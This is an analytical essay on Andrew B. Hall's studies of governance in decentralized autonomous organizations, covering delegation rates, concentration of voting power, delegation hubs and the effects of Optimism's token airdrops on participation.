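# Andrew B. Hall's research on blockchain governance and its lessons for digital democracy

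## Why does Hall study democracy in blockchain organizations?

Andrew B. Hall is a political economist at Stanford University. His earlier research was on American elections, and he now mainly studies how online platforms and AI companies make decisions that affect the public. Much of this later work is about decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members make decisions by voting on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share so that no single operator can rewrite it. Hall has published two main empirical studies of DAOs, one on how members of 18 DAOs hand their votes to others and one on token rewards at a project called Optimism.

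Hall turned to DAOs because large internet companies had offered their users a vote and hardly anyone had used it. DAOs also struggle with turnout, but they publish every vote, and the results take effect. They are still an odd place to study democracy, since most of them run blockchain services and they usually allocate votes by token holdings.

### How a DAO makes a decision

A project that wants a DAO first issues governance tokens, tradable digital assets that give their holders votes. People receive them in an airdrop, a free distribution to accounts that meet chosen criteria, or buy them on the open market. The tokens are held in wallet addresses, which are accounts on the blockchain, and one person may have many. Under token-weighted voting, each token counts as one vote. Most DAOs use this rule, according to the article *decentralised autonomous organisations*, although in theory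 a DAO can adopt any rule. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, compares the members to shareholders, except that a blockchain counts the votes.

A member who wants the DAO to pay a team of developers from its treasury writes a proposal, which other members debate, usually on a forum. To put it to a formal vote, she typically needs a minimum number of tokens, called the proposal threshold. While voting is open, every token holder can vote directly or rely on a delegate. A holder who delegates assigns her tokens' votes to another address but keeps the tokens, and she can normally take the votes back at any time. Political theorists call a system that lets each voter choose between voting directly and delegating "liquid democracy."

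When voting closes, a smart contract (a program on the blockchain that carries out its rules automatically) counts the tokens on each side. It then checks the total against the quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a valid result. If the proposal passes, the contract releases the money, often after a fixed delay, so the developers do not have to wait for a manager to honour the result.

In *Governance FAQs*, Hall advises young projects to keep an emergency veto, and he expects a foundation to oversee early votes until the community is active enough to do without one. Some projects also hold their first polls off the blockchain, which spares voters the transaction fees.

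### Why low turnout worries Hall

In April 2009 Facebook asked its roughly 200 million users to choose between its old terms of service and new ones. Only 0.32% voted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), and about three quarters of them chose the new terms. At the next vote, in June 2012, 342,632 of more than 900 million users voted, or 0.038%, according to company figures in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Facebook held another vote that December, and Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reported that 668,872 of more than a billion users voted.

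Hall's explanation is that people open Facebook to see what their friends are up to, and governing it is work. He gave this explanation to Kiger (2023), in *Inside a Government Where People Are Paid to Vote*, when Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all trying out ways to consult the public about AI.

The Facebook record fits that explanation, but the low turnout may reflect users' lack of power as much as their idleness. Facebook had promised to treat a result as binding only if 30% of users voted, though in 2009 it waived the rule and accepted a result that had gone its way. In June 2012, 87% of voters wanted to keep the existing policies, and in December 88% did, but Facebook adopted the new ones both times. A user who expected this had little reason to study the documents, and the Los Angeles Times estimated that just working out the differences in 2009 took an hour. Researchers at the time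 dismissed the 2009 vote as "democracy theatre", as ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported. DAO votes help to separate the two explanations because their results are usually binding. If people still don't vote, the kind of powerlessness Facebook users faced is a weaker explanation.

Hall also worries about who does turn up. He told Kiger that political extremists volunteer to moderate online forums to push them toward fringe views, and that such capture is very common in online governance. In *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), he made much the same point about school boards, city councils and primary elections. He gave no figures in either interview, and the Facebook votes don't provide evidence of capture, since no small faction won anything in them.

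Anyone can work out what it would cost to take over a DAO. In a16z crypto's *The web3 governance lab*, Hall and Eliza Oak, a political scientist at Yale, describe "governance attacks", in which an adversary buys enough tokens to take control, much as a corporate raider buys shares. Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens at $1 each and a treasury of $30 million. If only 5 million tokens ever vote, an attacker can buy slightly more than 5 million from holders who never take part, outvote everyone else and send the treasury to himself. If 40 million tokens regularly vote against such proposals, he needs more than 40 million, and the attack costs more than it yields. (This ignores the effect of his own buying on the token price, which would make the attack more expensive.) A quorum of 10 million votes in favour would double the cost of the first attack, and a delay before execution would give members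 time to notice. Hall recommends both, but in this example high turnout protects the treasury more than either.

### The argument for representatives

In a16z crypto's *Lightspeed Democracy*, Hall and Porter Smith, a deal partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that DAOs rely too heavily on referendums, and they propose a remedy.

When many other people vote, one more ballot almost never changes the result, so a sensible person will not study the question and may not vote at all. Hall and Smith trace this "paradox of voting" back at least to the French mathematician Condorcet in the 1790s. In his FAQ, Hall uses the standard formula, in which a person's probability of voting rises with pB − C + D. Here p is the chance that her vote changes the outcome, B is what the outcome is worth to her, C is the cost of voting and D is the satisfaction of taking part. For a small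 token holder, p is close to zero. Even in a closely contested vote at Uniswap, a decentralized exchange, on whether to charge fees on certain transactions, the margin was about three percentage points, far more than an ordinary holder could supply. Her decision therefore depends on C and D, and in a DAO, C includes transaction fees and the hours spent reading technical proposals. A large holder's p is not negligible, so token-weighted voting gives the wealthy a stronger reason to vote as well as more votes.

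Hall and Smith add to this a premise from the economist Mancur Olson. A measure that gives five people $200,000 each and costs everyone else a few cents will have five energetic supporters and almost no organized opponents. It passes more easily when the other voters know less. Hall and Smith write that small groups of token holders in some decentralized organizations have already pushed proposals that benefit only themselves, but they don't give a specific example.

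Representation is supposed to help because it leaves voters with less to do. A voter who cannot follow every proposal can perhaps compare a few candidates every so often. Shareholders already work this way. Apple's owners elect a board instead of voting on the technical design of the next iPhone. James Madison defended representation in the *Federalist Papers* partly on the ground that citizens of a large republic could not all travel to one assembly. Hall and Smith see complexity as the comparable obstacle today.

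Representatives may neglect the people who chose them, so the argument ends with oversight. Delegates must want to keep their positions, and token holders must know enough to judge them. Hall and Smith suggest paying delegates, perhaps guaranteeing them a period in office, and funding independent reporting on how they vote. Delegates would audit the DAO's paid staff and control its budget, while token holders would keep a few large decisions, such as one budget vote a year. Hall and Smith describe an "accountability flywheel" in which delegates do better work when voters watch more closely, which makes watching seem worthwhile.

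Hall and Smith reason from Athens, the American founders and corporate boards, and they give no figures for turnout or delegation in any DAO. Their claims are therefore hypotheses about DAOs, and the weakest step is the one from referendums to representatives. Delegating lowers C, since a holder makes one choice instead of many, but it does little to raise p, since a small holder's choice of delegate will rarely change an outcome either. Only data can settle whether the saving in effort is enough to make holders delegate. Hall says in the FAQ that being able to delegate does not mean most people will.

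The comparison with parliaments is also loose, because a DAO delegate's supporters can withdraw their votes on any day, while a member of parliament keeps the seat until the next election. In theory this keeps delegates honest, but it also requires token holders to monitor them constantly, which representation was meant to spare them. For this reason, Hall proposed periodic elections and special "Election Days" in *What the History of Democracy Can Teach Us About Blockchain Governance*, so that voters could all review their delegates at the same time.

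### DAOs as a laboratory

Political scientists have few chances to test their many theories about constitutions, because countries seldom change their institutions and no government will let a researcher change them as an experiment. Hall and Oak argue in *The web3 governance lab* that DAOs let political scientists test these theories, much as online marketplaces let economists test auctions and incentives. ("Web3" is the industry's name for online services that run on blockchains and spread ownership through tokens.) A DAO has to write its rules in code that anyone can read. Many projects also rewrite their rules often, trying out vetoes, second chambers and citizens' assemblies within a few years of each other.

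A blockchain also records each vote with its time and the address that cast it. In a companion piece for a16z crypto, Hall and Oak point out that researchers can also see voters' financial holdings, and so can check whether conflicts of interest go with different voting behaviour. Secret-ballot elections offer no comparable records. Real money is also at stake. The Optimism DAO's treasury held tokens worth $4 billion when Kiger wrote about it in 2023. More recently, in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall listed DAO proposals among the "low-stakes environments" in which researchers could try out AI governance agents. Both descriptions can be true, since token holders may have a lot to lose in a vote that hardly matters to anyone else.

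Calling DAOs a "laboratory" is somewhat of an overstatement, because the researcher doesn't decide which ones get the treatment. DAOs change their own rules, perhaps because turnout has collapsed or the token price has jumped, so a simple before-and-after comparison will mix up the effect of the new rule with the effect of whatever prompted it. To separate the two, a study needs a quasi-experiment, in which some rule or event outside the subjects' control stands in for random assignment.

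The records also have gaps. One trader may vote from ten addresses, so a count of active addresses can overstate how many people took part. The records may also miss much of the bargaining that precedes a vote. Jake Brukhman, head of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, concluded in June 2026 that after half a decade of experiments, governance had turned out to happen almost everywhere except on the blockchain, Weiss reported.

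DAO members also chose to join. They bought tokens, or earned them by using a blockchain product, and they can sell their tokens and leave if a vote goes badly. Leaving a city is harder, and ordinary Facebook users have no token price to watch. These differences limit how well findings from DAOs apply elsewhere. If people with money at stake and an interest in the technology still don't vote, that is a bad sign for platforms whose users have neither, but high turnout in DAOs may not carry over to those platforms.

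Voting power in DAOs also depends on wealth. Polymarket, a prediction market, sends disputes over whether an event happened to the token holders of a network called UMA, where a few large holders, or "whales", often decide the result, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Weiss cites. In the FAQ, Hall accepts token voting where everyone wants the same thing, such as a profitable business, and they only need to find the best way to get it. Where members want different things and must compromise through a vote, he says each person needs a vote. Rules about speech on a social network look much more like the second case, yet most DAO data come from token votes. Hall and Oak grant that some lessons from DAOs may not apply to voting in the physical world.

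### Hall's positions and funding

Hall is a professor at Stanford's Graduate School of Business and a senior fellow at the university's Hoover Institution. He also directs Free Systems, a research lab on AI and politics that he launched in late 2025, and works for companies with an interest in his subject. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, published by Free Systems in January 2026, he disclosed consulting income from a16z crypto, the blockchain arm of Andreessen Horowitz, and from Meta, Facebook's parent company. His current Hoover Institution biography still lists him as a research advisor to a16z crypto, and also as an advisor on AI governance to the company Forum AI. It describes his work for Meta as having ended after eight years.

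The a16z tie matters most for the DAO research because the firm invests in crypto projects, including Optimism, the subject of one of Hall's two main studies. Oak was a research intern at a16z crypto in the summer of 2023. In the same disclosure, Hall says, "My writing is independent of this advising," and adds that he speaks only for himself.

Hall argues for representatives, and at least one of the firm's investors now shares that view. Ali Yahya, a general partner at a16z crypto, wrote in June 2026 that the industry had spent ten years relearning that direct democracy is a bad idea, according to Weiss. That agreement is not evidence of bias, and Hall has been blunt about low turnout in the kind of organization his client invests in. Anyone can also download the votes and recount them. His tie to the firm is more likely to affect which projects he studies and how hopeful he is about fixing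 them.

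## How many people vote or delegate, and who holds the power?

Most holders of governance tokens don't delegate, even though delegating would spare them the work of following every proposal. In *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative* (2024), Hall and Miyazaki found that holders in 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain assigned only about 17% of voting tokens to someone else. The delegates who received those tokens voted on about 33% of proposals on average. Low participation can also give a delegate more power, because someone with a small share of all the tokens can cast a large share of the votes.

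### From Lewis Carroll to smart contracts

Lewis Carroll proposed something like liquid democracy in 1884. In the twentieth century, the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that television and telephones were starting to make it possible on a large scale, as Hall recounts in his a16z crypto summary of the study, *What happens when anyone can be your representative*. The best-documented use is by the German Pirate Party, according to *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022). Party members used the platform LiquidFeedback, which made a professor the most powerful Pirate, according to a *Der Spiegel* headline cited in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021).

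On LiquidFeedback, delegations pass along a chain. If Ann delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla casts all three votes. Ann can still vote directly on any question, and doing so suspends her delegation. A simple count of Carla's votes therefore overstates her power. *New Research on Power in Liquid Democracy* (Nitsche, 2026) describes an alternative measure called "expected voting weight", which allows for the chance that people like Ann will vote directly.

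Votes are harder to take back from a DAO delegate. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) describes a common design in which the contract takes a snapshot of balances and delegations for each proposal, so Ann has to take her votes back before the snapshot if she wants to cast them herself. Delegated votes also can't be passed on. If Ann delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla gets the votes from Ben's tokens but not from Ann's, as Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*.

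### Who delegates, and to whom

Hall and his co-author Sho Miyazaki collected blockchain records from January 2021 to December 2023, covering more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. They chose DAOs that used liquid democracy and had held votes on proposals steadily over a meaningful period. This suits a study of delegation, but it leaves out DAOs whose members lost interest, so participation across all DAOs is probably lower than in this sample.

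Holders with medium-small balances delegated most often. This fits the voting formula in Hall's FAQ, since a large holder's ballot can matter and a very small holder may not think delegating is worth the transaction fee. In *Liquid Democracy*, a video for the Hoover Institution, Hall (2025) called the pattern "bottom up" and consistent with the hope that people with little reason to follow governance can still have their votes counted.

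However, addresses that had voted more often in the past were also more likely to delegate. Hall concludes in the a16z summary that delegation seems to be an extra option for active voters and does little to draw in people who weren't participating. The small holders who delegate are mostly ones who had already taken part.

The effect of delegation on turnout depends on how often the chosen delegate votes. Suppose a token holder votes on four proposals out of ten. If she delegates to someone who votes on nine, her tokens count in five more decisions. If she picks an average delegate, who votes on about three, they count in about one fewer.

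Delegates who voted more often received more tokens, which suggests to Hall that holders choose with at least some information. The causation could run the other way, since delegates who receive other people's votes may feel obliged to use them. Better evidence that holders pay attention comes from MakerDAO, which issues loans in its own digital currency. *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd* classed a vote as correct if it supported a proposal that significantly raised the token's value or opposed one that significantly lowered it. When a delegate's share of correct votes was one standard deviation higher, the tokens delegated to her grew 1.5 percentage points faster in the following month. Some holders seem to notice how their delegates vote, or at least what happens to the price afterwards.

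The 33% figure may understate how actively delegates participate. Hall and Miyazaki count an address as a delegate if at least one other address has assigned votes to it. That definition includes a trader who keeps tokens in one wallet and votes from another, and someone whose friend once assigned her a few tokens and forgot about it. Neither promised anyone they would vote. If the figure is a simple average over delegates, it also gives a delegate with ten tokens the same weight as one with a million. Since active delegates hold more, a typical delegated token is probably voted more than a third of the time.

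The trader with two wallets also inflates the 17%, because his votes never leave his hands. The average conceals large differences between DAOs as well. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, reconstructed the delegations in five DAOs up to June 2025. They included self-delegation, the step by which a holder activates her own votes. By their counts, 92% of delegations at Uniswap went from an address to itself, but only 29% did at the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which registers readable names for blockchain addresses. (These are shares of addresses, so they say nothing about how many tokens moved.)

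### Other measurements of participation

Later researchers also find low participation, but they count different things.

| Source | Where and when | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Miyazaki | 18 Ethereum DAOs, 2021–2023 | Voting tokens delegated to others | 17% |
| Pahari and colleagues | 36 Ethereum DAOs, September 2025 | Outstanding tokens registered to vote | 21% |
| *Concave is the New Linear* | DAOs in general, from earlier research | Circulating tokens that take part in votes | About 5% |

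Turnout cannot exceed registration, because only registered tokens can be used to vote, and often they aren't. The 21% registration figure includes self-delegation, so it is not evidence that delegation has grown since Hall's data end. Pahari and colleagues also chose DAOs with large treasuries and recent votes, which probably makes participation look higher than it is across all DAOs.

Counting voters instead of tokens gives even lower numbers. *Slaying the Dragon*, a review of the field by Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), cites one study in which only 1 to 2% of eligible voters took part in the latest votes, and another in which DAO participation averaged about 6.3%, compared with 70 to 80% in traditional corporations. Counts of voters are sensitive to the thousands of wallets that hold a few dollars' worth of tokens, while counts of tokens depend much more on what a few large holders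 do.

Some of the participation gap between DAOs and corporations comes from where tokens are held, rather than from apathy. Stockbrokers hold shares for their customers and can pass on the right to vote, but crypto exchanges generally don't. Pahari and colleagues found more than 10% of outstanding tokens on centralized exchanges, and another 3.5% in lending services and decentralized exchanges, many of which have no function for registering to vote. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, the outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake. But only about a quarter of the tokens held elsewhere are registered, so most of the shortfall needs another explanation.

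Participation is higher in some DAOs. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) examined DAOs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain whose version of liquid democracy rewards voters. According to Messias and Ide, it found high engagement.

### Do delegation hubs help?

A delegation hub is a website where token holders can compare delegates and assign votes to them. The better ones show each delegate's positions and voting record. Several DAOs in the sample built hubs during the study period, which let Hall and Miyazaki estimate the hubs' effect using difference-in-differences.

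Difference-in-differences compares the change in delegation in DAOs that build a hub with the change over the same months in DAOs that don't. In a hypothetical example, delegation rises from 16% to 23% in the first group and from 16% to 19% in the second. The method subtracts the second group's three-point rise from the first group's seven-point rise and attributes the remaining four percentage points to the hub, whereas a before-and-after comparison would attribute all seven.

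Those four points can be attributed to the hub only if delegation would have changed by the same amount in both groups without one. This "parallel trends" assumption would fail if, for example, a DAO launched a hub in the same month that it recruited well-known delegates, or just before a bitterly contested vote, because either event would raise delegation by itself. Researchers usually check whether delegation followed similar trends in the two groups before the change, which can make the assumption more believable but can't prove it. With only 18 DAOs, one unusual case could also shift the estimate considerably.

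Hall and Miyazaki concluded that hubs significantly increase both delegation and voting. In the Hoover video, Hall said hubs raise "overall rates of delegation" by roughly 25%, while a16z crypto's *Election special* (2024) reported that tools for finding delegates boost "participation" by 25%. These claims differ because a delegated token adds to turnout only if the delegate votes. In *Liquid democracy in the wild*, a talk on the same study, Hall says that hubs increase delegation and "in turn" voting, which suggests that the 25% refers to delegation.

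If 25% is a relative increase, as seems likely, a hub would raise delegation from 17% of tokens to about 21%. Delegates who vote a third of the time would cast a little over one of those four extra tokens per hundred on a typical proposal. Where only 5% of tokens are voted to begin with, that would raise turnout by more than a quarter, but more than 90% of tokens would still go unused.

### Three percent or thirty percent?

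Hall and Miyazaki found "substantial clumping" of delegated tokens on the most popular delegates, whom Hall calls "super delegates". These delegates look more powerful when their tokens are measured as a share of votes cast rather than of total supply. Suppose a DAO has 100 tokens and only 10 are used to vote, including 3 controlled by one delegate. She controls 3% of the supply but casts 30% of the votes, and she needs only three of the other seven votes for a majority.

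In the a16z summary, Hall stresses that even the most powerful delegates tend to hold a relatively small fraction of circulating tokens, and that their share of the vote is large mostly because other people don't vote. He is right about the cause. If holders of another 20 tokens voted, the delegate's share would fall to 10%, even though she would have as many tokens as before. The majority who usually don't vote can also matter in an emergency. Pahari and colleagues report that a prominent member of a DAO called Indexed Finance warned the others about a proposal that endangered the treasury, and enough of them voted at the last minute to defeat it.

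But a smart contract counts only the votes it receives, so the 30% decides the outcome. The holders of many absent tokens also couldn't vote them in time, because they hadn't registered before the snapshot or had left the tokens on an exchange. In mid-2024 a trader known as Humpy accumulated enough Compound tokens to pass a proposal that directed part of the lending service's reserves to a vault under the trader's control, according to Balietti and colleagues. The other holders could in principle have outvoted him. By 2025 Hall was giving this danger more weight, and he warned in the Hoover video that super delegates could undo decentralization unless voters watch them closely.

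The gap between the two figures can be much wider in practice than in the example. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) covers Uniswap from September 2020 to April 2022, when the top voter controlled about 7 million votes on average. That was 46% of the votes cast, but only 0.7% of the billion tokens Uniswap had issued. Concentration declined gradually over the period. On Cardano, a blockchain with its own system of delegates, the ten largest delegates held 48.7% of active voting power in March 2026, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026). That works out to under 8% of the circulating supply.

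Other studies of votes cast also find that small groups decide the results. In *Blockchain Governance*, Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024) calculated the smallest number of active voters who could have swung each result at Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap, and in most votes the number was quite small. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters with more than 5% of the total on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Fifteen voters with just over 5% each would be enough to produce that figure, so it is weaker evidence of concentration than it may seem. A European Central Bank paper published in March 2026 also reported heavy concentration at four DAOs, but The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* notes that its data come from 2022 and 2023. The data therefore overlap with Hall's period and can't show whether concentration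 has changed since.

Delegation only partly explains why voting power is concentrated. In 39 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest token holders had more than half the voting power. In a fifth of the DAOs, the combined share of the ten largest delegates was more than five percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. The difference was 19.5 points at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, and negligible in about 40% of the DAOs with delegation.

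Messias and Ide argue that delegation amplifies existing inequality, but their numbers are mixed. At Compound, 19 addresses own half the tokens and 13 delegates control half the delegated power, which supports their claim. At Uniswap, delegation seems to spread power out, since no more than eight addresses own half the tokens while 16 delegates control half the delegated power. The comparison is rough because some of the largest holders may be treasuries that don't vote. I think the wealth gap explains more of the concentration of power than delegation does, though the two clearly reinforce each other in some DAOs.

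### Hall's design advice

Hall recommends that DAOs build hubs, that delegates publish their goals, background and expertise, and that DAOs reward delegates who vote regularly or penalize those who don't. He also suggests paying holders to delegate. Only the advice on hubs rests on a causal estimate. The rest is reasonable inference from patterns in the data.

To limit clumping, he advises hubs not to sort delegates by the number of votes they already have. Messias and Ide criticize Tally, a popular hub, for sorting by voting power by default, which shows newcomers the most powerful delegates first. Neither team tested the effect directly, and Messias and Ide rely partly on research into product rankings at Amazon. Famous delegates might attract votes however they are sorted. At Compound, the delegates with the most supporters include the investment firms a16z and Polychain. (Hall advises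 a16z, but this recommendation would reduce the firm's visibility if it had any effect.) A hub could easily test this by showing some visitors a random order and comparing their choices with everyone else's.

Another remedy is to let holders split their votes among several delegates. The 0x Protocol does this, and it was the only DAO where Pahari and colleagues found delegated power less concentrated than direct voting power. With only one case, we can't tell whether splitting was the reason.

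### Why theorists feared too much delegation

Before they had data from DAOs, researchers worried mainly that people would delegate too readily. Suppose nine people must decide a question that has a right answer. Eight are each right 60% of the time, and the ninth, an expert, is right 70% of the time. If all nine vote independently, the majority is right about 76% of the time. If the eight delegate to the expert, the group is right only 70% of the time, because it loses their independent opinions.

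*Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* reports one tightly controlled experiment and one based on a perceptual task. In each, some participants could delegate to better-informed people and others could abstain. Participants delegated more than the researchers expected, and groups with delegation did worse than groups in which everyone voted or in which people could abstain.

Hall concludes from the DAO data that low participation is the more basic obstacle. This is compatible with the experimental results, because the people in the experiments had already agreed to take part and knew who the experts were. A token holder, by contrast, has to notice the vote, find a delegate and pay a transaction fee. But low delegation doesn't remove the theorists' worry that a few people's judgment will replace many people's. This can happen when 17% of tokens are delegated if hardly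 anyone else votes.

Some theorists would not try to increase delegation. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), which cites Hall and Miyazaki, points out that many token holders are investors with small stakes in many projects, and that following more than a few would take them a lot of effort. It argues that partial abstention may work better than common forms of delegation. This argument is good when the only aim is to reach the right answer, but tokens that abstain don't help protect a treasury from a takeover.

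## Do token rewards bring more people into governance?

Paying people to delegate seems to have worked at Optimism, at least for a while. Hall and Oak (2023), in *What Kinds of Incentives Encourage Participation in Democracy?*, studied about 1.2 million addresses around an airdrop in February 2023. They found that the airdrop drew new people into governance and had larger effects on small holders. It is much less clear whether those people wanted anything beyond the next payment, or how long they stayed.

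### What Optimism paid for

Optimism runs a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply than Ethereum itself. Its DAO had two chambers: a Token House, where voting power depended on how many OP tokens a member held, and a Citizens' House, where each member had one vote. Optimism set aside 19% of its initial token supply for airdrops. Users knew more airdrops were coming, but not when, or what they would reward.

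According to Optimism's *Airdrop 2* (2023), the second airdrop sent 11,742,277 OP, worth about $28 million, to 307,965 addresses on 9 February 2023. Optimism published the criteria that day and applied them to a snapshot from 20 January, so nobody could read the rules and then act to qualify.

The delegation reward depended on how many tokens an address had delegated and for how long. Delegating 20 OP for 100 days was just enough to qualify. Delegated tokens earned 42% annual interest, up to 5,000 OP per address. A second reward refunded 80% of transaction fees, known as "gas", to addresses that had spent at least $6.10, up to a limit of $500. Bonuses then multiplied an address's total by up to two if it met further criteria, such as using applications in six different months.

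| Reward | Addresses | OP distributed | Average per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 57,204 | 6.8 million | 119 OP (about $284) |
| Gas refund | 280,057 | 2.5 million | 9 OP (about $21) |
| Whole airdrop, with bonuses | 307,965 | 11.7 million | 38 OP (about $91) |

Hall and Oak describe the recipients in their abstract as active participants in Optimism's governance. This overstates the recipients' involvement, since about four in five did not qualify for the delegation reward and got their tokens for using the network.

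### Before and after the announcement

Hall and Oak measure the effect in two ways. First, they take the number of tokens people newly delegated each day and fit one line to the days before 9 February and another to the days after. The jump between the two lines is the estimated effect of the announcement, assuming that delegation would otherwise have continued on its earlier trend.

Optimism put 11.7 million new tokens into people's wallets that same day, and its announcement, *OP Drop #2* (2023), included a link for delegating them. The jump therefore combines the effects of the news that delegating earns rewards, the extra tokens, and the reminder to use them. The DAO's first vote on a protocol upgrade, due that month, might also have attracted some delegators.

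The reward was also not a complete surprise. In *Give Incentives to Solve Voters Apathy*, an earlier thread on Optimism's forum, members had asked for the next airdrop to reward governance. One had noticed around 300 wallets voting with a single token each and suspected that they were "airdrop hunters". If some people had already delegated in the hope of a reward, the jump on 9 February understates the total effect of rewards.

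Even so, I find this comparison fairly convincing on the narrow point that the airdrop made more people delegate.

### Larger and smaller rewards

Hall and Oak also ask whether people who received more tokens went on to participate more. The biggest rewards went to people who were already delegating, so the researchers control for each address's past delegation and use the remaining differences in reward, which come mainly from gas refunds and bonuses. For example, two addresses might each have delegated 100 OP for 100 days, but one got back $8 of the $10 it spent on fees, while the other got back $320 of $400. If the second address then delegates more than the first, the researchers would attribute the difference to the larger reward.

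The method works only if heavy users of the network were no more likely than light users with the same delegation record to later take part in governance. That is doubtful, since someone who spends $400 on fees has more reason to care how the network is run.

In *Did OP Airdrop 2 Increase Governance Engagement?*, their summary for Optimism's forum, Hall and Oak also treat the airdrop's bonuses as unrelated to governance, but two of the four bonus criteria were for delegating. An address had to meet three of the four to get a 50% bonus, so every address that got one had met at least one delegation criterion.

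Some of the effect may also be automatic. An address delegates its whole OP balance, so when an address that already delegates receives new tokens, its delegate gains those votes even if the owner never notices. The results for voting and for first-time delegators don't have this problem.

A cleaner test would compare addresses just above and just below the $6.10 minimum. But addresses that barely qualified got back about $5, which is too little to show the effect of a $91 or $284 reward.

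### What Hall and Oak found

Delegation rose noticeably after the announcement, including among wallets that had never delegated before. People with larger rewards voted more and delegated more, mostly to other people rather than themselves. The effect on delegation was stronger for addresses that had held few tokens. Voters also spread their votes across more delegates, which should slightly reduce the power of the most popular ones.

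The stronger response from small holders is a little surprising, because the delegation reward was proportional to the tokens delegated, so they stood to earn less. Perhaps more of the large holders who were willing to delegate had already done so.

Hall and Oak call the increase in delegation "large" but don't give the size of any effect in their public summaries, so it is hard to tell how much delegation the $28 million bought. Optimism counted 293,000 delegating addresses on the day of the airdrop. If the airdrop raised that number by a tenth, each new delegating address cost nearly $1,000, or about $550 counting only the delegation rewards.

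### Were people farming the next airdrop?

"Farming" means doing whatever a project seems likely to reward, then collecting and selling the tokens. The Block reported in *OP token trades down after second airdrop reward from Optimism* that OP fell about 13% on the day, probably because recipients were selling. Hall and Oak accept that the prospect of more rewards explains much of their result. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Effects of Retroactive Rewards on Participating in Online Governance*, they wrote that delegation rose "in anticipation of earning future rewards".

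It is harder to tell whether this kind of delegation is worth having. One participant in the forum thread had predicted that most users would do "the exact minimum to secure the bag" by delegating without caring to whom and never checking again. The second airdrop paid the same amount whether or not the delegate ever voted.

Hall and Oak reply that voting rose too, although the airdrop hadn't rewarded it. This is evidence against the simplest kind of farming, but Optimism kept its future criteria secret, so a careful farmer had good reason to vote as well. Hall told Kiger that later rewards might cover making proposals or commenting on them, and he described the arrangement as trusting Optimism to pay and then acting "like a good citizen". Secret criteria are harder to game, but they also make it impossible to tell whether people are participating out of civic duty or because they have guessed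 what will be rewarded.

Some people are probably both. A small holder who replied to Hall and Oak's forum post wrote that an earlier airdrop had made them want to learn about the network, and that they now visited its chat server daily and were working to raise their voting percentage. Airdrops may also attract useful work beyond governance. *Just Trading Opportunists?* (2026) found that they increased outside contributions to blockchain projects' code.

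Optimism tried to fix the incentive in September 2023 with its third airdrop, which paid 19.4 million OP to 31,870 addresses, an average of about 609 OP. According to Optimism's *Airdrop 3*, people whose delegate had voted received extra, though a single vote in six months was enough to count.

Hall and Oak leave open whether the scheme is cost-effective, how long Optimism can keep paying, and whether repeated rewards for the same act will produce "mindless" delegation. They suggest trying rewards that people can't sell, such as an "I Voted" badge. They also point out that OP's low price at the time gave people less reason to sell and leave.

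### A cheaper way to buy votes

A DAO could instead pay for votes directly. In a16z crypto's *Paying People to Participate in Governance*, Hall and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a game theorist at the University of Chicago, design an auction for this. Each holder tells a smart contract the lowest payment for which she would vote. If the DAO needs *n* tokens to vote, the contract accepts the *n* lowest bids and pays each of those bidders the lowest rejected bid.

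Suppose a DAO needs two votes, and four people with one token each would vote if paid at least $1, $2, $4 and $7. The DAO pays the two people with the lowest prices $4 each. Neither gains by overstating her price, because her own bid doesn't set her payment, and if she bids more than $4 she gets nothing. The person whose true price is $4 could be one of the two by bidding $1.50, but the DAO would then pay her only $2.

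The argument depends on each bidder having one token, which is rarely true in a DAO. If the person who bid $1 also owned the $4 token, she could bid $6 for it and raise the payment on her first token from $4 to $6. Large holders could therefore push up the price. The auction also does nothing to make voters read the proposals, and Hall and Bueno de Mesquita warn that it could attract bots or people who vote blindly.

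### The fifth airdrop

Hall later helped the data team at OP Labs, a company that develops Optimism's software, design and analyse the fifth airdrop. On 9 October 2024 it allotted 10.4 million OP to about 54,700 addresses, mainly to reward people for using many different applications. Optimism's *Did OP Airdrop 5 Increase User Retention Rates?* reports the results. Its design is stronger than that of the study on the second airdrop, but its outcomes cover only use of the network, not voting or delegation.

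Optimism calculated a reward for each address and paid only those whose reward reached 50 OP. An address with a calculated reward of 49 OP was probably much like one with 51, except that it received nothing. A regression discontinuity design fits the trend in later activity on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump between them. The main risk is that people adjust their behavior to land just above the cutoff, but Optimism hadn't announced it, and the team found no sign of this in the data.

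The study measured "retention", the number of days on which an address made a transaction, apparently as a share of all days in the period. The airdrop raised retention by 4.2 percentage points over 30 days and 2.8 points over 60 days, each with a standard error of 0.8 points. The 30-day estimate was 7 to 11 points when the team compared only addresses very close to the cutoff, and about 3.5 to 5.5 points when it included addresses further away. All the estimates were positive, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

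The effect is small when measured in days. An increase of 4.2 points over 30 days is about 1.3 extra active days, and 2.8 points over 60 days is about 1.7, so the second month added only about 0.4 of a day. Recipients had to make one transaction to claim their tokens and would need another to sell them. If the study counted those transactions, people collecting and cashing in their rewards could account for much of the effect.

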